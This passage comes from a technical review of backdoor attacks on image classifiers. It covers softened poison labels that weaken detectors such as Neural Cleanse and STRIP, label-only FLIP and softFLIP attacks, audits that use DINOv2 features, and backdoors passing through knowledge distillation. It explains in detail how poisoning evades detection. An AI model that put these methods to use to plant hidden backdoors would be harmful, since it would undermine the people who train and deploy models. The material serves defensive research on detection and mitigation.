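In five of the fifteen comparisons, the detector's accuracy was already below 0.6 with hard labels, so it had little room to fall when the labels were softened. Accuracy fell in the other ten, though two of ABS's drops were only about five points, which could be chance with roughly 200 models per test.

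#### Why the search misses the trigger

In clean models, the patches that Neural Cleanse found had an average size of 50 over the ten classes. In models backdoored with BadNets using hard labels, the average for the target class was only 9. With softened labels it rose to 46, so the optimiser was evidently finding much the same patch that it would have found without a backdoor.

It can do so because its objective adds a size term to a cross-entropy term. The planted trigger is small, so its size term is low. With hard labels, the trigger also makes the model almost certain of the target class, so the cross-entropy is close to zero and no other patch has a lower total. With softened labels, the trigger still makes the model predict the target class, but with low confidence, so the cross-entropy stays high. A larger patch made of ordinary "bird" features has a higher size term but makes the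 model confident, so its total can be lower than the trigger's. ABS also favours a high score for the target class when it reconstructs a trigger. Its average scores for the target class fell in nine of the ten groups of BadNets models.

The outlier test has a weakness of its own. When the target was class 0, the average patch sizes in the hard-label models were 10 for the target and between 26 and 72 for the others. The median was 46.5 and the median distance from it 12.5, so the target's anomaly index works out at

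(46.5 − 10) / (1.4826 × 12.5) = 1.97

This index is just below the threshold of 2, although the class's patch is less than half the size of any other. Natural patch sizes vary so much between these ten classes that Neural Cleanse can miss even an obvious outlier, which helps explain why it scored only 0.695 before any softening. With softened labels, the index for the same class is about 0.35.

A defender could change the objective. Wang and colleagues already adjust λ so that the patch changes the prediction on more than 99% of clean images, and a low-confidence trigger can meet that condition. The problem comes from the cross-entropy term, which keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the target class has the highest score. If the loss instead dropped to zero as soon as the target class had the highest score, the smallest successful patch would again be the best. Li and colleagues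 did not test such a change. They found that increasing λ tenfold let Neural Cleanse recover triggers at somewhat lower confidence, though it still missed the least confident ones.

### Detectors that do not read confidence

Peng and colleagues tested only STRIP and Neural Cleanse, and Li and colleagues tested only detectors that reconstruct triggers. Other detectors use the network's internal representations, the training data, or the course of training. Low confidence on triggered inputs doesn't necessarily defeat these detectors, but softened labels may also change the evidence they use.

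Activation clustering, a representation-based method, compares hidden-neuron activations across training examples that the model assigns to the same class. The model may classify both a real bird and a horse stamped with a trigger as "bird", but for different reasons, so their activations should form separate groups. In a 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues consider such filters effective against many patch attacks with changed labels.

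Softening could make the representations of poisoned and clean examples more alike. Qi and colleagues kept true labels on some of their triggered images to get this effect, so a defender shouldn't assume that softening leaves these detectors unaffected. Peng and colleagues expected softer labels to reduce the unusually strong neuron activations that some defences detect, but they didn't measure this.

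Checks on the training data may hold up better. Turner and colleagues found mislabelled images by ranking the training set by the loss of a separate classifier trained on clean examples. That classifier has never learned the trigger, so the backdoor's confidence doesn't affect the ranking. Relabelling by chance gives a smaller share of triggered images wrong labels, but a clear picture of a horse labelled "bird" is just as suspicious when 40 other triggered horses keep their true label. The repeated pattern also remains in the data, although Peng and colleagues point out that a human inspector would find it harder to associate with one class.

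Detectors based on training dynamics follow the loss of each example as training proceeds. One that looks for examples with an unusually fast drop to near-zero loss would probably miss softened poison, since the average loss on such examples can't reach zero unless the network memorises individual labels. If 60% of the triggered horses have the label "bird" and 40% "horse", the best shared prediction still leaves an average loss of

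−0.6 · ln 0.6 − 0.4 · ln 0.4 = 0.67

while the loss on clear clean images approaches zero. A detector could therefore look for examples whose loss stays high. Ambiguous pictures and honest labelling mistakes would also show up, so the defender would have to check whether the flagged images share a pattern. A large network may eventually memorise the conflicting labels, so this signal should be clearest before training ends.

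These options depend on what the defender can access. Activation clustering requires the poisoned examples, data checks require the training set, and monitoring training dynamics requires control over the training run. A defender who trains a model on data from elsewhere can use all three methods, but the customer in *LSP Framework* receives only the finished model and can't use any of them.

Such a customer could instead test whether small changes to an input change the model's prediction. Abbasi and colleagues describe run-time detectors that compare predictions under controlled corruptions of the image. If softening the poisoned labels makes a backdoor more fragile, a slight blur should often change the prediction for a triggered horse image from "bird" back to "horse". Predictions for unfamiliar or ambiguous clean images may also change, so the test would need a threshold set on clean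 inputs.

### Detection when the defender smooths every label

A defender who smooths every label also lowers the model's confidence on triggered inputs, which could in principle cause their own detector to miss them. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the best prediction for a triggered image gives the target class a probability of 0.91 and has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A STRIP threshold of 0.28 bits, copied from a model trained on hard labels, would miss every such image.

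STRIP avoids this error if the defender sets the threshold by running clean images through the same smoothed model, because smoothing raises their entropy too. A blend that would otherwise get 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes gets 0.55 and 0.37, and its entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.54 bits. The gap between that blend and a prediction that would be fully certain without smoothing shrinks from 0.97 to about 0.8 bits. The entropies of clean and triggered images could overlap more in real networks, because a smoothed model may be much less confident on new images than the loss function implies, as it was in Struppek and colleagues' face recognition tests.

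Neural Cleanse should be affected even less. Smoothing caps confidence at 0.91 for every class, which adds about 0.09 to the cross-entropy of any successful patch, whether trigger or natural features. The trigger is still smaller than the natural patches, and the outlier test compares classes only within one model. Softening the poisoned labels, by contrast, raises the cross-entropy of the trigger alone.

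These are predictions from the loss function. Peng and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested detectors only with labels softened by the attacker. They kept the clean labels hard, so we can't tell from their results whether a defender's own label smoothing weakens detection.

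## Attacks that change only the labels

In the experiments above, the attackers who softened poisoned labels also stamped a trigger on the training images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that false labels alone are enough to plant a backdoor, so a defender who takes their own photographs and pays strangers only to label them can still be attacked. The paper's attack, FLIP, leaves every training image untouched and gives some images a wrong hard label. A variant, softFLIP, uses soft labels, so comparing the two shows what softness adds within a single attack. In both, the attacker writes the labels and the defender trains on them in the usual way.

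### How FLIP chooses its labels

The attacker first trains a network on a conventionally poisoned dataset, with trigger-stamped images and false labels, and saves its weights at intervals. The attacker uses this network only to record how the weights change as a backdoor forms, and never gives it to the defender.

The attacker then searches for soft labels that would move a network the same way using clean images. Take one of the saved sets of weights, θ. A training step on a batch that includes stamped images leads to new weights θₛ. A step from the same point on the same batch, but with the stamps removed and adjustable soft labels, leads to θ꜀. The search changes the labels to reduce

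mismatch = ‖θₛ − θ꜀‖² / ‖θₛ − θ‖²

If the search achieved a mismatch of 0 at every step, the labels would have exactly the same effect as the stamped images, and the defender's network would end up identical to the backdoored one. In practice the match is imperfect, so the two networks diverge.

Finally, the attacker converts the soft labels to hard ones. Most images get their correct label back, and only those whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class are given that class instead. The strength of the attack depends on how many labels the attacker flips.

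### What a thousand flips achieve

In the main experiment, the attacker wants a network trained on CIFAR-10 to classify trucks as deer when a sinusoidal wave is added to the image. Flipping 1,000 labels, 2% of the training set, made the network classify 99.4% of trucks with the wave as deer. In Jha and colleagues' results table, clean accuracy falls from 92.38% to 90.68%, a loss of 1.7 percentage points, although they state the loss as 1.8.

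These success rates are for truck images only. When the attacker wanted the model to classify triggered images from all nine other classes as deer, 1,000 flips achieved 88.9% and 1,500 achieved 95.6%. The type of trigger also mattered. A small patch in each corner needed only 300 flips to reach 95.3%, while a trigger of three altered pixels reached 29.9% with 1,500 flips.

The network has not simply learned to call trucks deer with or without the wave, because clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. That is 170 of the 10,000 test images, so even if all of them were trucks, they would make up 17% of the 1,000 trucks in the test set. A simpler attack, which relabels randomly chosen trucks as deer, does make the network call trucks deer without a trigger. It reached 94.9% with 5,000 flips, but this meant relabelling every truck in the training set, and clean accuracy fell to 83.0%.

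FLIP also mostly relabels trucks as deer, although nothing in the method requires this. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 flipped images in a label set that Jha and colleagues had released, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". The attack's success depends on which trucks it selects. Flipping 1,500 random trucks gave a success rate of 23.0%, against 99.8% for FLIP. Choosing the trucks whose pixels most resemble the wave raised the rate only to 32.0%.

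The training set contains no triggered images, so this backdoor works entirely through generalisation. The attack makes the network respond to features of ordinary trucks that the wave also activates. The earlier argument about average labels concerns the network's best prediction for triggered images in the training set, so it can't explain this backdoor, and the thresholds of 1/2 and 1/C for the target's share of a poisoned label don't apply.

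### softFLIP, the attack without rounding

softFLIP keeps the soft labels from the search and mixes them with the truth:

softFLIP label = w · true label + (1 − w) · label from the search

A higher weight w makes the attack weaker. At 0 the defender gets the labels exactly as the search produced them, and at 1 the labels are clean. Jha and colleagues write this weight as α, but it is not a smoothing factor.

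They also trained networks on rounded versions of the same labels. The table gives attack success for the wave trigger, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each figure is an average over ten trained networks.

| Weight on the true label | ResNet-18, soft | ResNet-18, rounded | ResNet-32, soft | ResNet-32, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% (92.97%) | 95.2% (92.59%) | 100% (90.04%) | 100% (89.82%) |
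| 0.4 | 96.0% (93.13%) | 89.7% (92.87%) | 100% (90.11%) | 99.9% (90.00%) |
| 0.6 | 95.6% (93.25%) | 90.0% (93.25%) | 99.9% (90.45%) | 99.9% (90.25%) |
| 0.8 | 86.1% (93.67%) | 57.3% (93.56%) | 99.0% (91.02%) | 99.0% (91.08%) |
| 0.9 | 33.6% (93.91%) | 3.9% (94.12%) | 25.3% (91.95%) | 29.2% (92.21%) |

On ResNet-18, soft labels clearly helped the attacker. At w = 0.8 they raised success by 29 points without reducing clean accuracy. On ResNet-32 they made almost no difference. Up to w = 0.8 the rounded labels already worked nearly every time, so soft labels could not improve on them. At w = 0.9 the rounded labels worked much less often, but soft labels still did no better. Jha and colleagues say softFLIP is the stronger attack, based on a graph for ResNet-18 with the wave trigger, the combination that favours it most.

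It isn't clear what "rounded" means in most rows. At w = 0.9 the true class should make up at least 90% of every label, so rounding the finished label would restore the correct class and the attack would fail. But with the four-corner patch, rounded labels at w = 0.9 still gave 100% success. Either the labels were rounded before mixing, so the "rounded" labels are soft, or the mixing used raw scores instead of probabilities. The paper's descriptions allow both readings.

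The comparison is plainly one of hard against soft labels only at w = 0, where no ground truth is mixed in. Soft labels had a small but consistent advantage there. Their clean accuracy was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher in all four combinations of network and trigger, and their attack success rate was equal or up to 3.5 points higher.

FLIP is harder to beat than the rounded labels because it flips the labels of only the most useful images and leaves all the other labels correct.

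| Network and trigger | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, wave | FLIP, 500 flips | 93.55% | 49.0% |
| ResNet-18, wave | softFLIP, w = 0.8 | 93.67% | 86.1% |
| ResNet-32, wave | FLIP, 1,000 flips | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| ResNet-32, wave | softFLIP, w = 0.8 | 91.02% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-32, patch | FLIP, 500 flips | 91.59% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-32, patch | softFLIP, w = 0.9 | 90.85% | 100% |

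With the patch trigger on ResNet-32, 500 hard flips made the attack as successful as the weakest softFLIP labels tested did, and left clean accuracy 0.7 points higher. A small error in all 50,000 labels can apparently reduce accuracy more than a complete error in 500. Jha and colleagues report only whether attacks succeeded, so we don't know how confident these networks are on triggered images, or whether confidence-based detectors would catch them.

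### Why soft labels can carry more of the attack

The gradient formula from earlier explains what the attacker gains from softness. By the chain rule, one image contributes

Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) · ∇zₖ(x)

to the gradient on the network's weights, where ∇zₖ(x) is the direction in weight space that raises class k's logit for image x. If the attacker changes the label by Δq, this contribution changes by

−Σₖ Δqₖ · ∇zₖ(x)

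The attacker wants these changes, added up over a batch of clean images, to equal the difference that stamped images would have made. With hard labels and ten classes, the attacker can choose among only nine changes per image, all at full size. Soft labels let the attacker combine those nine changes in any proportions, as long as no class's weight becomes negative. A thousand images can then each contribute a little, even when no single label flip would point in the right direction. Rounding to hard labels discards the small contributions and enlarges the few that remain to full size.

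Soft labels still can't exactly match the gradient from the stamped images, because a batch of 256 images gives the attacker only 256 × 9 = 2,304 adjustable numbers, while ResNet-32 has about half a million weights. The match only has to be good enough, and Jha and colleagues found that it became so after roughly 200 batches, almost one pass through the data. Until then, the gradient from the altered labels pointed the same way as the gradient from correct labels. It then turned abruptly towards the backdoored network's gradient.

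Uniform smoothing doesn't give anyone this control. It changes the label's value for each class k by α · (1/C − yₖ), which depends only on the class the image already has. Every truck gets the same new label, so the label carries no more information than before, and anyone who knows α can undo the smoothing. With α = 0.1, two trucks both get 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for "deer". softFLIP at w = 0.9 might give one of them 0.93 for "truck" and 0.05 for "deer", and the other 0.99 and 0. This difference pushes the network to learn whatever distinguishes the first truck from the second.

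The softness of the labels is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are. If Jha and colleagues mixed probabilities, as their main definition implies, the patch attack succeeded every time even though every label gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.90. Ordinary label smoothing, which plants no backdoor, gives the correct class a similar probability of 0.91.

### When the defender trains differently

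Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 with hard flips and the wave trigger, and found that it usually still worked when the defender trained differently from what the attacker had assumed. With 1,500 flips, labels designed with ResNet-32 achieved a 98.0% attack success rate on ResNet-18, compared with 82.4% for labels designed with ResNet-18 itself. When the defender also used a different optimisation algorithm, 1,000 flips were enough for 99.2%. VGG-19, a much larger network, was harder to attack, and 1,500 flips achieved only 69.5% even when the labels were designed for it.

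The attack also transferred to a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The defender retrained only the final layer on the flipped labels, and 1,500 flips designed with ResNet-32 gave an attack success rate of 40.2%. Since the other layers stayed fixed, the attack must have relied on features the network had already learned.

Knowing the training images mattered more than knowing the network. With 1,500 label flips, an attacker who had seen 60% of the images reached 92.4%, compared with 74.1% for one who had seen 40% and only 21.8% for one who had seen 20%. Jha and colleagues conclude that the flips exploit a property of the data more than of a particular training run.

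None of these experiments includes a defender who smooths the labels, but the softFLIP formula suggests what would happen. Smoothing multiplies every departure from the truth by 1 − α, so the part of the attack that survives is

(1 − α) · (1 − w) · (label from the search − true label)

With α = 0.1 and w = 0.8, the factor in front is 0.18, the same as for w = 0.82 without smoothing. On ResNet-18, attack success fell from 86% to 34% between w = 0.8 and w = 0.9, so smoothing could somewhat weaken an attack in that range. It should have very little effect on stronger attack settings, where success hardly changes with w. This calculation omits how smoothing affects the length of time that the clean part of each label continues to influence training, so the prediction needs to be tested experimentally.

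### Auditing labels with features that never saw them

A defender can also try to find and delete the examples with flipped labels. The usual filters examine the internal features of a network trained on the suspect data. Jha and colleagues tried three of them against 1,000 flipped labels with the wave trigger. Two left the attack's success rate above 96%. The third, SPECTRE, reduced it to 1.3%. It looks for unusual directions in the features using statistics that resist outliers.

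Dey and Islam asked whether the weakness lies in the tests or in the features. They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels, and first checked that they could reproduce the attack. With the wave trigger, three runs averaged 89.47% clean accuracy and 99.73% attack success, against the published 89.87% and 99.8%. With the patch trigger, clean accuracy again matched, but attack success was 32.4% against a published 99.9%. They put the patch in only one corner, while the published figure is for all four, so the gap isn't a failed replication. They draw no conclusions about defences from the patch result and use the wave for everything else.

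Their neighbour test compares each image with the 20 images whose features are most similar, and counts how many have a different label. They ran it on three sets of features, from the poisoned network, from DINOv2 (a public image network trained without labels), and from a ResNet-32 trained on correct labels. The measure is AUROC, the chance that the test finds a random flipped image more suspicious than a random unflipped one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for an attack that turns dogs into cats:

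| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, which never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row shows that this kind of network produces good features for the test as long as it hasn't fitted the false labels. A network that has learned to classify certain dogs as cats places them among the cats, where their neighbours have the same label. The setup in the last row isn't a usable defence, because a defender with correct labels has nothing to audit.

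The best audit in Dey and Islam's work compares an image's DINOv2 features with the average features of each class, and flags the image if its features match another class better than its own. Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and retrained to see whether better features lead to safer models.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
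| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Class-average audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Class-average audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

The audit did better than SPECTRE while deleting less than a third as many images. Dogs and cats are harder because some dogs look so much like cats that a false "cat" label matches the labels of many of their neighbours. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs whose DINOv2 neighbours were at least half cats, but no trucks whose neighbours were at least half deer. Part of the remaining 24.30% is ordinary error, since a network trained on correct labels still mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats.

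A high detection score didn't guarantee a safe model. On dogs and cats, a standard method for finding label errors had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average audit (0.959 versus 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, attack success was 67.3% with the standard method and 25.7% with the audit. AUROC measures how well a method ranks all 50,000 images, while the defender deletes only the highest-ranked ones.

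An attacker who knew about the class-average audit could choose label flips so that the audit caught only 1.4% of them. But avoiding the audit also weakened the backdoor. In the retraining experiments against this attacker, the backdoor succeeded about 24% of the time with the audit, and deleting images had lowered that rate by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

The main concern is that the audit may not work on less familiar images. Dey and Islam tested it only on CIFAR-10, where DINOv2's features separate the classes so well that a simple neighbour vote classifies 96.3% of images correctly. In medical scans or satellite images, similar examples might not cluster by class, and an image's neighbours would then be weak evidence of whether its label is right.

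### Whether an audit could handle soft labels

Dey and Islam did not test soft labels, and their audits need one assigned class per image. A defender could assign each image the class with the most weight in its soft label, but if the true class has more than half the weight in every label, every image will then appear correctly labeled.

A soft version of the neighbour test could compare an image's whole label with the average label of its neighbours:

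difference = ½ · Σₖ |qₖ − average qₖ of the neighbours|

A hard flip surrounded by correctly labelled images of its true class scores 1 for disagreement with its neighbours. Uniform smoothing adds nothing to the score, because it changes all the neighbours' labels in the same way. A softFLIP label with w = 0.9 scores at most 0.1 if its neighbours share its true class, since the attacker controls only that much of the label's weight. Whether 0.1 stands out depends on where the labels come from. It is suspicious in a dataset that should contain only hard or uniformly smoothed labels. It is ordinary if ten people label each image, since one dissenting vote has the same effect, or if the labels come from a teacher network, whose probabilities vary by that much between two ordinary images of trucks.

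Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024), in *Partner in Crime*, apply the same reasoning from the attacker's side. Their attack has no trigger and targets federated learning, where participants train a shared model on private data and send only weight updates to a server. Malicious participants put soft labels on images from classes other than the source and the target. Sun and colleagues argue that spreading a change over many classes keeps each part small and hard to notice. Because the server never sees the labels, their experiments test defences that inspect the updates.

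Even with a sensitive test, the defender would still have to decide what to delete. FLIP concentrates its changes in 2% or 3% of the images, but softFLIP can alter every label slightly, so removing the worst 6% would leave most of the alterations in place. Replacing labels makes more sense than deleting images, for example by giving each image the average label of its DINOv2 neighbours. This would cancel differences that vary at random between similar images, but not those that follow a visible feature the neighbours share.

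A simpler option is to keep only the top class of each label. If the true class holds more than half of every label, this restores the original dataset, whatever the attacker did with the rest. If it holds less in some labels, rounding may turn those into hard flips. Existing audits can look for these flips, but they have the same difficulty with dogs that resemble cats. Rounding also removes the information about similar classes that makes soft labels useful, so it suits a defender who accepted soft labels for convenience better than one who is training a student model from a teacher.

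## Distillation experiments: training on a teacher's soft labels

A teacher's soft labels can spread a backdoor or suppress it, depending on who trained the teacher and who supplied the images. An attacker may have poisoned only the images or backdoored only the teacher. A defender can also use distillation to repair a model that already has a backdoor.

### The distillation loss

The student usually learns from two targets at once, the dataset's label and the teacher's output. Both networks first divide their logits by a temperature τ:

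pₖ(τ) = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The student then minimises

loss = (1 − u) · cross-entropy with the dataset label + u · τ² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as the two differ more. The teacher weight u ranges from 0, where the student trains only on the dataset's labels, to 1, where it trains only on the teacher's softened probabilities. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that a higher temperature produces.

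Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a horse are 10 for "horse", 5 for "deer" and 2 for "bird". The temperature determines how soft the student's label is.

| Temperature | "horse" | "deer" | "bird" | Extra pull on "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the effect on the student when something in the picture raises the teacher's "bird" logit from 2 to 3. The teacher term pulls each student logit with a strength of τ times the difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, so the column gives τ times the increase in the teacher's probability for "bird". This change affects the student about 200 times as strongly at a temperature of 5 as at a temperature of 1, although "horse" remains the top class throughout.

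### Changing only the temperature

In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) distilled a backdoored ResNet-34 into a smaller network, MobileNet-V2, using clean CIFAR-10 images with correct labels and a teacher weight of 0.5. The attacker builds the teacher, but the person training the student chooses the temperature. The backdoor's attack success rate on the teacher was 99.87%.

| Temperature | Student's clean accuracy | Student's attack success rate |
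|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.04% | 21.09% |
| 3 | 89.91% | 96.00% |
| 5 | 89.75% | 97.43% |
| 7 | 89.39% | 97.53% |
| 9 | 89.66% | 97.12% |

Every row uses the same teacher, images and dataset labels, so this experiment comes closer than any other image experiment here to isolating the effect of softness. Softer labels helped the attacker a great deal. The jump between temperatures 1 and 3 fits the arithmetic above, where the small probabilities go from having almost no influence to a noticeable one. Wang and Zhao conclude that moderate temperatures such as 5 leave the student most vulnerable, but the results from 5 to 9 differ by less than half a point, and they report one value for each setting.

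A higher temperature softens the labels, but it can also give the teacher more influence overall, because the factor τ² only approximately balances the two parts of the loss. With the temperature fixed at 5, raising the teacher's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the student's attack success rate from 18.5% to 86.1%, and a weight of 0.9 increased it to 99.5%.

A cleaner test would train one student on the teacher's probabilities and another on its top class alone. None of the image studies in this section ran this test. The second student would probably be much safer, since the teacher's top class for a clean image is usually correct. It might not be entirely safe, because a backdoored teacher may mislabel some images in a way that favours the target class, and FLIP showed that a few well-chosen wrong hard labels can plant a backdoor.

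### A clean teacher labels poisoned data

Suppose the defender has a trustworthy teacher, but the attacker has poisoned the dataset's images and labels. The dataset contains an image of a horse with the trigger, labeled "bird". The teacher never learned the trigger, so it gives the image a high probability of "horse".

At a temperature of 1, the two parts of the loss are equivalent to cross-entropy with a single blended label. A teacher weight of 0.3 produces a label of roughly 0.7 "bird" and 0.3 "horse", the same kind that an attacker gets by relabelling only some of the triggered images. Here the defender softens the label, and "horse" has the larger share once the teacher weight exceeds about one half. At a weight of 1, the false label "bird" has no effect.

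A higher temperature should help a clean teacher suppress a backdoor. With two classes and a teacher that is 99.3% confident in "horse", the teacher weight needed for the student to predict "horse" falls from 0.50 at a temperature of 1 to 0.30 at a temperature of 5. Raising the temperature strengthens the influence of clean and backdoored teachers alike, so the same setting that spread the backdoor in Wang and Zhao's experiment should suppress one here. This prediction is calculated from the loss and still needs to be tested in an experiment.

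In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and Wu (2025) varied the teacher weight at a fixed temperature of 5. For an ordinary attack with a trigger and changed labels, raising the weight from 0 to 1 reduced the student's attack success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero on CIFAR-10, and from above 80% to near zero on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose with the teacher weight because the teacher's labels were better than the poisoned ones and more informative.

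#### Images that mislead the teacher

This protection fails if the clean teacher assigns the poisoned images to the target class. Ma and colleagues arranged this with adversarial examples. They slightly altered pictures of deer until the teacher classified them as frogs, added a small white patch, and kept only the images that the teacher still classified as frogs. Both parts of the loss then train the student to classify these images as frogs, and all of them contain the patch.

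At test time, the deer images have the patch but not the other alterations. The results below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 epochs of training.

| How the training images were altered | Success, teacher weight 0.5 | Success, teacher weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, no poison | 4% | 3% |
| PGD, many small gradient steps | 99% | 99% |
| One pixel | 82% | 56% |
| FGSM, a single gradient step | 68% | 24% |
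| CW, the smallest change that works | 13% | 6% |

The strongest version of the attack worked equally well when the student learned only from the teacher. Across all teacher weights in the sweep, the PGD attack's success rate stayed above 70% on CIFAR-100 and above roughly 80% on CIFAR-10. Changing the temperature can't protect the student here, because it never changes which class has the highest probability in the teacher's output.

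The weak results at the bottom of the table show that a label pointing to the target class isn't enough for the attack to succeed. Ma and colleagues explain that the student can associate either the patch or the alteration with "frog", and if it learns the alteration, the patch has little effect by itself. They also cite a less stable signal from the teacher in the FGSM and CW cases. Raising the teacher weight weakened these attacks further because it removed the attacker's hard label.

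The attack needs less poison than its stated poisoning rates suggest, because Ma and colleagues define the rate as a share of the source class. Their lowest rate, 10%, means 500 deer images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At that rate, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. Shrinking the student from 11.2 million to 3.0 million parameters didn't prevent the attack, which still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

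Their ImageNet evidence is harder to assess. They used an image generator to produce pictures between "Chihuahua" and "Egyptian cat", and report success rates of 90% to 98% for three combinations of teacher and student. When they put the patch on clean Chihuahua images in a later experiment, only 2% to 19% were classified as cats, and they conclude that the patch alone generalises weakly. The paper's definitions don't explain the gap between these results. Some students trained without poison also classified up to 39% of patched Chihuahuas as cats, so the CIFAR results support the attack more firmly.

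Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose teacher label changes under small transformations, but they leave testing this filter to later work. The filter could plausibly catch adversarial examples, which often stop working when slightly transformed. A defender who relies on a clean teacher still needs to know where the images came from.

### A backdoored teacher labels clean data

In the reverse case, someone else trained the teacher and the defender supplies clean images for distillation. The teacher would classify a horse image containing the trigger as a bird, but the distillation set has no such images. The teacher's labels for clean horses should be similar to those from a teacher without a backdoor, so training on them should not teach the student to respond to the trigger.

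Many ordinary backdoors do not survive distillation on clean data. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, trained teachers with ten different attacks and distilled each using 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Attack success was at least 94% in every teacher, but between 0% and 17.8% in the students, with an average of 5.5%. The small amount of data also lowered the students' clean accuracy to between 69% and 79%, compared with 90% to 94% for the teachers. *INK*, a 2023 paper on natural triggers, also found that ordinary backdoors often fail to survive distillation, and *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, a 2025 paper on language models, found the same for earlier language-model backdoors.

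#### When the images are synthetic

Developers who lack suitable images sometimes use data-free distillation, generating images or taking them from an unrelated source. Hong and colleagues found that the backdoor can pass from teacher to student this way. The synthetic images in the table come from a generator trained to produce inputs on which teacher and student disagree.

| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, synthetic images |
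|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets grid | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Trojan 3 × 3 patch | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% |
| Trojan watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Blended | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% |
| Trojan 8 × 8 patch | 99.6% | 17.8% | 57.2% |
| BadNets square | 97.8% | 9.1% | 37.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 94.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% |
| SIG | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |

The generator searches for inputs on which the teacher and student disagree. A trigger causes strong disagreement because the teacher responds strongly to it and the new student doesn't. The search can therefore produce something like the trigger, which the teacher then labels with the target class, so the student trains on poisoned data that nobody deliberately added.

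Another method trains the student on altered crops of a single large photograph. The teacher was not used to choose the crops, and none contained a planted trigger, but two backdoors still transferred to the student, with success rates of 99.6% for the BadNets grid and 100% for the Trojan watermark. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's soft labels can transfer a backdoor even without triggered images. They also note that the watermark resembles random noise, so some of the crops may have contained something similar.

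They attribute the weak transfer of the clean-label trigger to the smoother decision boundaries that soft labels create. Every student learned from soft labels, so the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the choice of images. Transfer also varied with the teacher. On synthetic images, replacing the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one reduced the success of the BadNets grid from 96.9% to 4.6%.

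Hong and colleagues' defence gives less weight to suspicious images and later trains the student to resist patterns that change its predictions. It reduced the BadNets grid's success rate from 96.9% to 0.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. Against the watermark learned from photograph cuttings, the success rate was still 21.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 20 points.

#### Why *BackWeak* passes through clean images

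Wang and Zhao's student networks became backdoored even though they learned from real, clean images. This happened because the attacker trained the teacher differently, starting with a clean network and then adding the backdoor with a faint pattern that had little effect on clean models.

The learning rate in this second training stage determined whether the backdoor passed to the student. The table shows results for ordinary distillation at a temperature of 5 and a teacher weight of 0.5, with learning rates given relative to the one used in the original training.

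| Learning rate for the backdoor | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's attack success | Student's attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as original | 91.17% | 100% | 3.64% |
| One tenth | 89.52% | 100% | 33.52% |
| One hundredth | 87.17% | 99.87% | 97.43% |

The backdoor worked almost perfectly in all three teachers, so a teacher's attack success rate doesn't predict that of its students. Wang and Zhao suggest that fast training creates a separate response to the trigger and leaves the teacher's output on clean images unchanged. Slow training, they suggest, mixes the trigger with features that ordinary images share, which slightly changes the soft labels of those images. The drop in the teacher's clean accuracy is consistent with this explanation. The strong effect of temperature is too, since a higher temperature makes these slight changes more pronounced in the labels the student trains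 on.

By this account, a teacher that overfits its trigger passes the backdoor to its student less effectively. Consistent with this, in a further test on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the attack's success rate on the student fell from 72.6% to 27.6% when the trigger looked exactly the same in every training image, which made it easier for the teacher to memorise.

The attack doesn't need an unusual trigger. With a plain white 5 × 5 patch, the teacher's backdoor worked on 98.5% of triggered images and the student's on 75.3%. The main attack also survived distillation on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but adds pictures from ImageNet. The student's 75.3% with the patch is far higher than the 4.3% that Hong and colleagues measured for a BadNets patch after distillation on clean images. The two experiments differ in architecture, amount of data and how the teacher learned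 its backdoor, but the learning-rate test makes the last of these the most likely cause of the gap.

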